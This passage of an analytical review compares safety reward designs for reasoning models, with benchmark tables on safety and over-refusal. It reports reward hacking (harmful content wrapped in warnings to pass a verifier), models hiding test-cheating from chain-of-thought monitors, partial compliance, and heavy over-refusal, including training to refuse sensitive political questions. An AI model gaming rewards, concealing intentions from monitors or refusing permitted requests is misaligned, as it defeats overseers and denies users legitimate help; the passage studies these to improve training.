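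With $\alpha = 0.05$, if every response earns a reward of 1, each shorter response gets an extra 0.025 and each longer one loses 0.025. The model is therefore trained to give shorter responses even when all of them are correct. A separate length penalty on correct answers also favors shorter responses.

The laboratory applied the adjustment only to general prompts and used ordinary advantages for safety and value prompts. Any effect on dangerous traces must therefore come from the model learning to be brief on general prompts and carrying that over. In the laboratory's comparison, a model trained with the adjustment did better on safety and value benchmarks than one trained without it. That is encouraging, but the laboratory doesn't report how often the traces were harmful before and after.

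### How much safer SafeWork-R1 became

The laboratory compared SafeWork-R1 with the Qwen model it started from. In this table, a higher score is better on every test:

| Test | What it covers | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Risky requests with images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | A mixture of safe and unsafe situations | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| SIUO | Harmless inputs that invite unsafe answers | 38.2 | 90.5 |
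| XSTest-Safe | Harmless questions that may sound risky | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| FLAMES | Adversarial Chinese prompts about values | 39.1 | 65.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| Olympiad | Competition problems | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |

In its summary, the laboratory claims an average improvement of 46.54% on safety benchmarks. This seems to be a relative gain, since the average of the first four tests in the table rose by only 25.8 percentage points.

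The XSTest result is good evidence that the model didn't simply learn to refuse. If the laboratory used all 250 of the benchmark's harmless questions, the number of failures fell from 22 to 2. The measure is lenient, though, because a partial refusal could count as a success. GPT-4o judged the responses, and a response passed if it was safe and wasn't a "full refusal".

SafeWork-R1 scored 11.4 points lower than the original model on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as how to format an answer. The laboratory describes this as no significant drop, which is harder to agree with because a drop of that size would bother many users. A habit of adding warnings might contribute to it, but so might the long-reasoning examples or the training for brevity.

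The comparison also combines the effects of several changes. The laboratory first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the original model to write long reasoning traces, then began reinforcement learning. The gains in science and mathematics probably come largely from the reasoning, and some of the safety gains might too.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem. The laboratory applied its method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 without any reinforcement learning. This model already wrote reasoning traces, so the laboratory skipped the supervised stage:

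| Test | Distilled model | After the laboratory's training |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (lower is better) | 21.8 | 0.5 |
| StrongREJECT (lower is better) | 62.0 | 0.2 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 69.5 | 99.3 |
| FLAMES | 31.6 | 72.2 |
| XSTest-Safe | 96.8 | 98.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| MATH-500 | 93.2 | 91.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 67.1 | 74.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.9 | 50.5 |

The safety scores improved greatly here, and we can attribute the change to reinforcement learning with more confidence. The model also got better at programming and competition mathematics, though two scores fell by about a point. This result suggests that people who use DeepSeek's distilled models were using models that could have been much safer.

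The laboratory trained on safety, values and general tasks with several rewards at once, so the result doesn't show how much the safety verifier contributed. The laboratory also doesn't report how often the model refused the harmful prompts, so its 99.3% score on Do-Not-Answer could come from either careful warnings or flat refusals.

Results on two other models were mostly similar. A version of InternVL3-78B improved from 71.0 to 88.6 on MM-SafetyBench, but its XSTest-Safe score fell from 100 to 98.8. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the laboratory reports a gain of 23.4 points on MSSBench, but the two scores it gives, 51.7 and 65.1, differ by only 13.4.

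### Testing with the judge used in training

The laboratory used the same safety verifier for its jailbreak tests that had supplied the reward, whereas Qwen used other judges in case its model had learned to exploit the guard.

The verifier rated 90.2% of SafeWork-R1's responses harmless when attacks were spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 60.6% for the original model and 81.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The laboratory reports average scores on single-turn attacks of 95.4% for SafeWork-R1 and 79.4% for the original model. The 79.4% is odd, because the original model scored 76.2% and 75.9% on the two types of attack listed, and an average can't be higher than both.

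When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found that SafeWork-R1 tended to add more risk warnings, and that the verifier didn't give answers a high harm score even when they contained harmful content. The laboratory presents this as a limitation of using a verifier for evaluation, but it should be more worried, because the verifier also supplied the training reward. If the model learned to surround harmful content with warnings, and the verifier gave that content a low harm score as a result, that would be a clear case of reward hacking. The laboratory doesn't say how often it found such answers, so they may have been rare, and the warnings may usually have come with harmless advice.

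The XSTest and FLAMES results are somewhat reassuring because the laboratory used judges other than its safety verifier to score them. The laboratory also had volunteers talk to SafeWork-R1 and four other models about safety and values. After discarding some data, it had 237 valid participants, and it reports that SafeWork-R1 performed about as well as the leading models.

The laboratory improved safety further by guiding the model while it was answering. The model generates four continuations at each step, and three scoring models rate them for safety, values and knowledge. A small controller sets the weight of each rating for the prompt. On 1,000 in-house prompts, this raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8, again according to a verifier. The laboratory says the gain was largest for safety because good responses to a violation often converge on "structurally recognizable refusal patterns".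 Some of the improvement could therefore come from more frequent refusals, but the laboratory gives no refusal rate for this test.

### Meituan's safety scores

Meituan tested LongCat-Flash-Thinking on private prompts in four categories and compared it with six other models. It reports "accuracy" without defining what counts as a correct response to a harmful prompt. Some of the results were:

| Model | Harmful | Criminal | Misinformation | Privacy |
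|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 93.7 | 97.1 | 93.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 84.3 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | 79.2 | 89.7 | 81.1 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 56.8 | 87.3 | 41.9 | 98.8 |

GPT-5's low scores probably reflect Meituan's standard as much as GPT-5 itself. The models' scores are close on privacy but far apart on misinformation, where developers may well disagree about what a model should refuse or correct. Meituan's "harmful" category also includes insults and adult content, which some developers allow in certain settings.

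These scores cover only the finished model and its competitors, so they don't measure how much safety the final round of training restored. None of the four categories tests for needless refusals either, so a model that declined every sensitive prompt might score very well.

### DeepSeek-R1-Safe and Chinese content rules

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek rated R1's safety without its risk control system as moderate, comparable to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of the full R1 model with further safety training. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that DeepSeek had no apparent involvement. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) uses the same name for a different modified version of R1.

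*DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, Zhejiang University and Huawei's introduction to the project, lists four steps: building a safety dataset, using it for supervised training, applying reinforcement learning, and testing safety and general ability. The data is in Chinese and English and draws on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". It includes reasoning traces about safety as well as safe answers, so the model could learn from examples how to think about a risky request before it received any reward.

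The introduction says only that the developers used RLHF and similar methods for the reinforcement learning. It doesn't name a scorer, give a formula, or say whether the reward covered the reasoning trace or how it treated refusals. It claims that the model became much safer while keeping its reasoning performance, but gives no scores. Anyone can download the weights, though running them with the supplied script requires at least eight of Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers.

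Huawei has been more specific about its aim. According to Reuters journalist Eduardo Baptista, the company called DeepSeek-R1-Safe "nearly 100% successful" in preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics. Chinese regulators require models to reflect "socialist values" before public release. TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* reports that the model beat Qwen3-235B and the original R1 in "security defense capability". Readers can't check either claim from the developers' introduction, because it doesn't include the test prompts or say who or what judged the responses.

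Huawei's stated aim of preventing discussion is very different from encouraging safe completions. Qwen3Guard's written definition covers only harmful falsehoods, so a truthful, careful answer about a sensitive event would pass. Under Huawei's aim, the same answer would be a failure and a refusal would be a success. If the reward followed that aim, Huawei would have deliberately trained the model to refuse some harmless questions.

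### The designs compared

No separate safety reward appears in the descriptions of LongCat-Flash-Thinking's reward system and DeepSeek-R1-Safe's training, though either developer may have used one. The table covers particular models, and their developers may now do things differently. Meituan has since published the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), and DeepSeek has moved on to the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

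| Model | Text scored for safety | Scorer | Combination with helpfulness | Treatment of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Trace and answer | Safety reward model | Each prompt gets one score or the other | No specific penalty described |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Trace and answer | Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4B | Helpfulness score, capped at −10 if unsafe | Reward capped at −5 |
| SafeWork-R1 | Answer; role of the trace unclear | Safety and value verifiers | Weighted sum | Labels for needless refusals; value verifier favours constructive replies |
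| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | Answer, through a general preference score | Preference reward model | One overall score | No specific penalty described |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

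## Lowering refusals through prompt mix and reward design

Neither DeepSeek nor Qwen has published an experiment that changes only one part of its safety reward. Academic groups have done so, mostly on models small enough to train many times. Their results suggest that developers can prevent much over-refusal by adding harmless requests to the training prompts, especially ones that sound dangerous, and rewarding useful answers to them. Qwen trained on harmful prompts only, so it had to rely on capping the reward for refusals at −5 instead.

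### Harmless prompts

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University describe a training recipe called TARS in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that writes no reasoning trace, and taught it to reason by training it to imitate about 3,600 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to harmful prompts. They kept this stage short because a model that imitates too closely gives much the same response every time, which leaves few distinct responses to compare during reinforcement learning.

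They then ran reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, with eight responses to each. Every prompt had a label, harmful or harmless, that decided its reward:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} \cdot \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ r_{\text{task}} & \text{for a harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

The format reward is 1 if the trace is between the correct tags and 0 otherwise. The task reward comes from GRM, a general preference reward model, and is mapped to the range from 0 to 1. For the safety reward, OpenAI's Moderation API scores the final answer for several kinds of harm. If the highest of these scores, $m$, is below 0.1, the reward is 1; otherwise, it is $1 - m$.

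Kim and colleagues chose the 0.1 threshold to give the model more freedom to explore. Every answer below the threshold gets a reward of 1, so tiny differences in safety score among those answers can't push the model strongly towards refusing, as they can under DeepSeek's formula.

In early runs, the team trained only on harmful prompts. The reward soon reached its ceiling, and responses became much shorter. The safety reward doesn't penalize a model for answering a question about Molotov cocktails with a refusal, a blank response or an irrelevant remark about cocktails being sweet, and the resulting model refused harmless requests too. A reward that stays near its maximum while responses get shorter is a good warning sign. Short answers to harmful prompts aren't bad in themselves, so a developer who sees this pattern should check whether the model still answers harmless questions.

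The team also tried five mixtures, with harmful prompts making up from 10% to 90% of the total. More harmful prompts made the model better at resisting HarmBench attacks, but it also refused more of the harmless questions in XSTest and reasoned for less time. A developer has to weigh these effects when choosing the mixture.

### Borderline prompts

Half of the harmless prompts in TARS were ordinary requests, such as a question about souvenirs from local markets. The other half came from OR-Bench, a public collection of requests that sound toxic but aren't. When Kim and colleagues left out the OR-Bench prompts, the model refused more often without becoming safer.

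This makes sense because a model can earn full reward on easy cases by refusing whenever it sees an alarming word. A question about souvenirs and a question about murder, for example, differ in nearly every word. That rule fails on "Which painkillers are poisonous to dogs?", because the person asking probably wants to keep the tablets away from a pet.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give clearer numbers for a DeepSeek model. Judging by its scores, it is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They used GPT-4o as the judge and added four scores for each response to a harmful prompt:

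- whether the trace assesses the danger
- whether the trace and answer are free of harmful content
- whether the trace and answer agree
- whether the answer offers useful, safe advice

In a second version, they added borderline prompts from FalseReject, another public collection. There the model earned reward for recognizing in its trace that the request was harmless, for answering accordingly, and for being useful. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of harmless requests refused:

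| Model | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average refused | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distilled model | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| Trained without borderline prompts | 42 | 36 | 65 | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| Trained with borderline prompts | 10 | 18 | 39 | 22.3 | 96.1 |

Training on the borderline prompts cut over-refusal by more than half and lowered safety by three points, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff. The FalseReject result is the weakest evidence because the training prompts came from the same collection, but results on the other two tests also improved. The final model still refuses almost five times as many harmless requests as the original.

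Sun and colleagues trained the version without borderline prompts on a mix that included harmless mathematics, coding and general knowledge problems, but it still refused nearly half of the harmless requests in these tests. Training on such problems evidently doesn't teach a model which alarming questions it may answer. That version also appears to be the one in the paper's main safety comparison, because the scores match exactly, so the near-perfect safety figures there come with heavy over-refusal.

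*CHASE* (2026), which concerns chat models that already had safety training, is a small counterexample. Harmless examples were unnecessary during reinforcement learning and became critical only in a later supervised fine-tuning stage. However, its model refused adversarial prompts only sporadically after the reinforcement learning, so there may have been little over-refusal to prevent.

### One reward per prompt or several per response

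TARS gives each prompt a single reward, as DeepSeek-R1's training did. Kim and colleagues also tried scoring harmful prompts with GRM, the preference model they otherwise used only for harmless ones. Both designs gave nearly the same trade-off between safety and refusals, but separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts covered a wider range and let developers choose a safer model. The paper calls separate rewards more effective, which is fair if that means more adjustable. The choice seems to matter little at safety levels that both designs can reach.

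Separate rewards also require a correct label on every prompt. A combined reward can do without labels, but it lets a high score for one quality make up for a low score on another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, use some of each. Their reward model scores every response for safety $s$, utility $u$ and honesty $h$, and the reward is

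$$R = F \cdot \begin{cases} s & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ \min\left(s,\ \dfrac{s+u+h}{3}\right) & \text{for a harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

where $F$ is 1 for a correctly formatted response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model refuses a harmless question and scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.7 for honesty. Its reward is 0.6, and a helpful answer that scores 0.9 on all three earns 0.9. If only safety counted, the refusal would win. The minimum also works in the other direction: a response with a safety score of 0.3 can't earn more than 0.3, however useful it is.

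Chen and colleagues also penalize the model for drifting from its original behaviour, but only on harmless prompts, so it can still change how it responds to harmful ones. On Qwen3-8B, a version with neither measure refused 14.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. The drift penalty alone cut this to 7.8%, the new reward alone to 6.6%, and the two together to 1.2%.

The safety figures from the same experiment are harder to trust. Chen and colleagues report an average error of 2.36% for the version that refused 14.4% of the time. In their main results, this average covers four tests, including the XSTest refusal rate, so a 14.4% refusal rate alone would bring it to at least 3.6%. They may have calculated the average differently here, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

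Their main results include a baseline with plain GRPO, the group-relative method without these additions. The table shows harmful responses on WildJailbreak, as judged by Llama Guard 3, and refusals on XSTest, both in percent:

| Starting model | Harmful: before | Harmful: plain GRPO | Harmful: full method | Refused: before | Refused: plain GRPO | Refused: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
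| Qwen3-4B | 43.0 | 34.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4 | 30.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 53.2 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 49.7 | 12.4 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

Plain GRPO caused the most over-refusal in the model it made safest. The two Qwen3 models rarely over-refused, but they hadn't become much safer either. A low over-refusal rate after safety training is therefore a good result only if the model also became safer.

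The full method made all four models much safer and kept refusals at 1.2% or below, though the reward deserves only part of the credit. It also has the model imitate a safe reference response to each harmful prompt, to deal with a failure that looks very different from the collapse in TARS. In preliminary runs with a safe-or-unsafe reward, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe, so they gave the model nothing to learn from. If a model answers a prompt safely 5% of the time, the chance that a group of eight contains both kinds of response is

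$$1 - 0.05^8 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$$

On the hardest prompts, the unsafe rate stayed high throughout training while the unsafe responses became more varied. A developer watching only the average reward could easily mistake this for slow progress. Plotting the share of groups in which every response is unsafe would reveal the problem.

### Competing rewards

In the later paper *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026), two of the researchers behind TARS, argue that a reasoning trace often only justifies a decision the model has already made. They want the model to work through a dangerous reading of the request before it decides, much as a model solving a mathematics problem can try a wrong approach and recover. So on harmful prompts they reward a harmful trace and a safe answer at the same time.

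They started from the TARS model as it stood after the imitation stage and used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, with a tenth of the harmless ones from OR-Bench. If $m$ is again the highest score from the Moderation API, the two rewards on a harmful prompt are

$$r_{\text{trace}} = \min\big(m(\text{trace}),\ 0.3\big), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - m(\text{answer})$$

The model gets no extra reward for making the trace more harmful than the limit of 0.3. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general preference score and GPT-5-mini's classification of whether the model refused.

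The first attempt added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole response. The model soon learned to give safe answers. Its traces then became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Group-relative advantages help explain this. Suppose four responses all have perfectly safe answers and their traces score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The answers all earn the same reward, so the advantages, which range from −1.34 to +1.34, depend only on how harmful the traces are.

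In the second attempt, the researchers left out responses that already had the highest score for answer safety. The traces now became less harmful, which was the opposite of what the researchers wanted. Harmful traces tend to lead to harmful answers, so the model reduced both together.

The successful method calculated two advantages for each response, one for the trace and one for the answer, and updated the model only on responses whose answer advantage wasn't zero. The traces became moderately harmful and then levelled off, while the answers stayed safe. Developers who combine rewards should plot each one separately, because the uncontrolled rise in trace harmfulness in the first attempt would have looked like normal improvement in the total reward.

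Kim and Kumar combine safety under attack and compliance with harmless requests into one score. Their model scores 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the version that applied the sum to the whole response and 0.892 for a version that rewarded only the answer. For all three, they averaged the weights of four training runs. They didn't test a fixed penalty for refusing, so their results don't show whether competing rewards would do better than a cap like Qwen's.

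The summary score, a quadratic mean, is also an odd choice for measuring a trade-off, because it favors lopsided results. A model with scores of 1.0 and 0.8 gets 0.906, more than one with 0.9 on both, and a perfectly safe model that refuses everything still gets 0.71. Kim and Kumar do plot the two scores separately. The method also has another benefit. When they forced harmful text into the start of the trace on dangerous prompts from the Fortress benchmark, the new model's answers scored 0.815 for safety, compared with 0.769 for the model rewarded only on its answers. However, anyone who runs such a model with its trace visible can read the harmful part.

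### Reinforcement learning or imitation

A developer could skip reward design altogether and have the model imitate examples of safe reasoning. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared the two approaches using prompts from STAR-1, a small set of safe responses distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One copy of each model imitated the STAR-1 responses. Another wrote its own and received a score for the trace and answer together from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general preference reward model. Higher is better on every test:

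| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 |
| + imitation | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 |
| + imitation | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 |
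| + reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 |

Reinforcement learning scores higher on both safety tests and most of the reasoning tests, although the margins over STAR-1 are small and Qwen3-8B lost a little on GPQA. Imitation also depends more on its training examples. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on another dataset, SafeChain, made it less safe, lowering its AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49.

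The comparison has a serious gap, because Jia and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe behaviour, so a model can raise its score by refusing more. Results from Chen and colleagues partly fill the gap, and show that reinforcement learning alone doesn't consistently reduce over-refusal compared with imitation. On Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO led to fewer refusals on XSTest than imitating STAR-1 did (2.0% compared with 6.8%), with about the same level of safety on WildJailbreak. On the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, GRPO led to more refusals than imitation did (25.6% compared with 12.0%).

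Kim and colleagues measured refusals when they compared TARS with imitation on the same prompts, and TARS had the better trade-off between safety and refusals. They also found that changing the share of harmful prompts barely affected the model trained by imitation, so the prompt mix was not a useful way to adjust that model's behavior.

Comparing refusal rates across these papers is risky. Sun and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter distilled model refused 30% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on STAR-1, while Chen and colleagues report 2.4%. The two groups must have trained or tested the model very differently.

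### Penalizing refusals of harmful requests

Qwen's cap applies to every refusal, whereas TARS, the competing-rewards model, and Chen and colleagues' method penalize refusals only on harmless prompts. A universal penalty also encourages safe completions on harmful prompts, where they are most valuable, and it doesn't require anyone to sort prompts by harmfulness.

Penalizing refusals may teach a model to comply partially. The model has to write something, and the easiest answer may be part of what the user asked for. If asked how to drug the neighbour's dog, for example, it might name two sedatives and leave out the doses. If the guard classifier passes that answer, training reinforces it. Refusals would fall, the helpfulness score would rise and the guard's safety rate would stay high, so only a different judge or a person reading the answers would notice the problem.

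A researcher could test this directly by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether refusing a harmful request lowers the reward, then grading how much usable help their answers contain. None of these studies did so, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The disagreement between Qwen's two judges after training is consistent with the objection, but it also has a simpler explanation.

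When Sun and colleagues removed the score for harmless content from their reward but kept rewarding useful advice on harmful prompts, the model's safety score on WildJailbreak fell from 98.4 to 66.4, the largest drop from removing any single part of their method. This suggests that rewarding usefulness on dangerous requests is safe only alongside a strong check for harm. The score was still above the model's starting score of 53.2, so the remaining rewards didn't make it more compliant than before. The usefulness score was meant to reward safe advice, so it is a gentler incentive than a penalty for refusing.

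The TARS experiment with GRM on harmful prompts is mildly reassuring. A general preference model probably gives low scores to many bare refusals, yet the trade-off stayed about the same. The main loss was that the safest settings could not be reached.

On this evidence, a developer with labelled prompts has little reason to penalize refusals of plainly harmful requests. Chen and colleagues kept over-refusal on XSTest between 0.4% and 1.2% without penalizing such refusals. However, their reward does not particularly favor a careful warning over a bare refusal. Sun and colleagues' usefulness score accepts a clear refusal of an unsafe request but gives extra credit for constructive advice.

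## Whether to score the reasoning trace

DeepSeek and Qwen both let a harmful reasoning trace lower a response's safety score. OpenAI instead recommends that automated graders not see the trace at all. The case for scoring it is that users can read an open model's trace, so dangerous text there can do harm. The case against is that the trace is one of the few places where an overseer can catch a model planning to misbehave, and a model penalized for writing such plans there may learn to leave them out.

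### Traces that users can read

A company that hosts a model can hide the raw trace or show users a summary, but a developer that releases the weights can't, because anyone who runs the model can see everything it writes. If the model lists three sedatives and their doses in its trace and then declines to help sedate a neighbour's dog, the user can still read the doses in the trace.

DeepSeek tested R1's safety with the reasoning trace hidden from the evaluator and with it included. On HarmBench, without the risk control system, *DeepSeek-R1* reports a safety score of 58.0% with the trace hidden and 35.0% with it included. If both scores come from the same responses, then for at least 23 of every 100 prompts, the judge (GPT-4o) rated the response safe without the trace and unsafe with it. On the other five benchmarks in the comparison, hiding the trace changed the score by at most 1.1 points.

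R1's traces still contained a lot of harmful material after training with a reward that covered them, but this doesn't show that the reward failed. R1's safety training was short, and DeepSeek gives no HarmBench score from before it, so the traces may have been worse to begin with.

DeepSeek blames R1's poor HarmBench results on copyright questions. R1 doesn't refuse, for example, when asked for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. That may explain why R1 does worse than other models, but DeepSeek doesn't offer it as an explanation for the 23-point gap, and it can't account for most of the failures. R1 scored 35% with its trace included, so it failed 65 of every 100 prompts. Copyright questions make up a quarter of the text prompts in the standard HarmBench set, so if DeepSeek used that set, at least 40 of those 65 failures were on other subjects.

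### OpenAI's experiment

The main evidence against scoring traces comes from Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and rewarded it for passing tests. The model found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, and often wrote in its trace that it planned to do so. GPT-4o caught 95% of this cheating when it could read the trace, but only 60% when given only the model's actions.

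The researchers then made GPT-4o's verdict on the trace part of the reward, so the model lost points when its trace revealed cheating. A little of this training made the model cheat less and become more capable. After a lot of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing this in its trace, so the monitor could no longer detect most of the cheating.

It is easy to see how this could happen with group-relative advantages. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and a trace that reveals cheating loses 1, and the model writes four responses:

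| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that fails the tests | 0 | −0.58 |
| Another honest attempt that fails | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheating, with a trace that reveals it | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheating, with a trace that doesn't | 1 | +1.73 |

Training makes the last response more likely. The researchers wanted to discourage cheating, but the penalty discourages it only when it is visible. If the model often solved the problem honestly, those responses would also earn 1 point, and training would push the model less towards hidden cheating.

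### Scoring the answer alone

Training changes the reasoning trace even when only the final answer is scored, because a high score also reinforces the reasoning that came before the answer. If clean-looking traces tend to lead to safe answers, rewarding safe answers also makes such traces more common.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found that training against a monitor that sees only the output can still make traces less informative. One reason is that a model that learns to make its answers look safe may carry the habit over to its traces. Drori and colleagues were able to reduce the problem, for instance by applying the penalty only to the words of the answer.

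Ordinary training seems to do less damage. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior, such as whether it is deceiving someone. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales doesn't appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully on average, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. But on tasks the model could do with less reasoning, its traces got shorter and harder to monitor.

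These findings are compatible. Most reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, which creates no particular pressure to omit from the trace how it solved them. Safety training penalizes outputs for looking harmful, so it is closer to what Drori and colleagues studied. A developer who switches from scoring the whole response to scoring only the answer should expect the pressure on the trace to decrease but not disappear.

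### OpenAI's rule and its exceptions

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains that the company hopes to preserve traces in which a model states that it intends to cheat, because such a model is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out.

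Developers have found the rule hard to follow. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's admission that graders had read traces during some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos and also affected two other models.

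OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning traces is mildly reassuring about DeepSeek-R1. Safety prompts probably made up only about 2% of the prompts in R1's final training stage, so there was little pressure on its traces. But DeepSeek trained a reward model specifically to penalize harmful reasoning, which could have a stronger effect per prompt than accidentally showing traces to a grader meant to judge something else.

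Some of the disagreement comes from the companies' different products, since OpenAI doesn't show users the raw traces of its hosted models. But OpenAI also said it hadn't directly supervised the traces of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in August 2025. It advised developers not to show those traces to users, though anyone who downloads the weights is free to ignore that advice.

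### Rewarding a trace for recognizing danger

A developer could also reward the model for recognizing in its trace what is wrong with a request. SAVeR², a method from Sun and colleagues, does this and also penalizes harmful content in the trace and answer. Before training, a language model writes notes for each harmful prompt on what a good safety assessment should include, what harmful content to look for, and what safe advice would be useful. GPT-4o then uses the notes to grade the responses. For the dog question, the notes might list the risk of killing the dog as something a good trace should identify, and names and doses of sedatives as harmful content.

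Sun and colleagues tested the results on Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that checks whether a model's answer is safe and, separately, whether its trace identifies why the request is risky. They compared SAVeR² with GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO, both of which used a single judgment of whether the response was safe. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Training | Safe answers | Traces that identify the risk |
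|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | None | 71.8 | 24.6 |
| | GRPO, single reward | 98.8 | 27.3 |
| | SAVeR² | 98.9 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | None | 85.1 | 38.4 |
| | GRPO, single reward | 99.9 | 40.9 |
| | PPO, single reward | 98.3 | 12.3 |
| | SAVeR² | 99.8 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | None | 94.6 | 38.0 |
| | SAVeR² | 98.8 | 73.0 |

The original R1 gave a safe answer without identifying the risk at least 56% of the time. These answers may have been safe by chance, or an alarming word may have triggered a refusal. Either way, the model's safe answers often had little to do with its written reasoning. SAVeR² cut the minimum rate of safe answers that didn't identify the risk to about 26%.

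With the single reward, the 14-billion-parameter model trained with PPO gave much safer answers, but its traces identified the risk only a third as often. A developer who measured only the answers would have missed this decline. It isn't clear whether the reward covered the trace, so the decline could come from scoring the trace badly or from not scoring it at all.

Removing parts of the SAVeR² reward from the 7-billion-parameter model gives some evidence that the penalty for harmful content didn't mainly teach the model to keep quiet about danger. Sun and colleagues combine the two benchmark measures into one score, which seems to give the trace about three times the weight of the answer. The full method scored 78.0, compared with 52.1 without the reward for recognizing danger and 46.1 without the penalty. (The full method's results on the separate measures imply a score of about 82, so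 one of the printed numbers is probably wrong, but the drops are much larger than that discrepancy.) Recognition almost certainly got worse without the penalty, but it should have improved if the penalty had mainly taught the model to keep quiet.

Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues trained the model to imitate 100 examples in which the response assesses the request, identifies and explains the danger, refuses, and suggests an alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewarded much the same pattern. A model could earn a good part of that reward by opening each trace with a competent paragraph about risk, even if that paragraph doesn't affect what the model does next. The reward for agreement between trace and answer helps, but an answer can agree with a paragraph that didn't influence it.

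Scoring traces could also make the model worse at reasoning. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues calculate one direction of change that would improve safety, $g_s$, and another that would improve performance on ordinary problems, $g_r$. When the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety update:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

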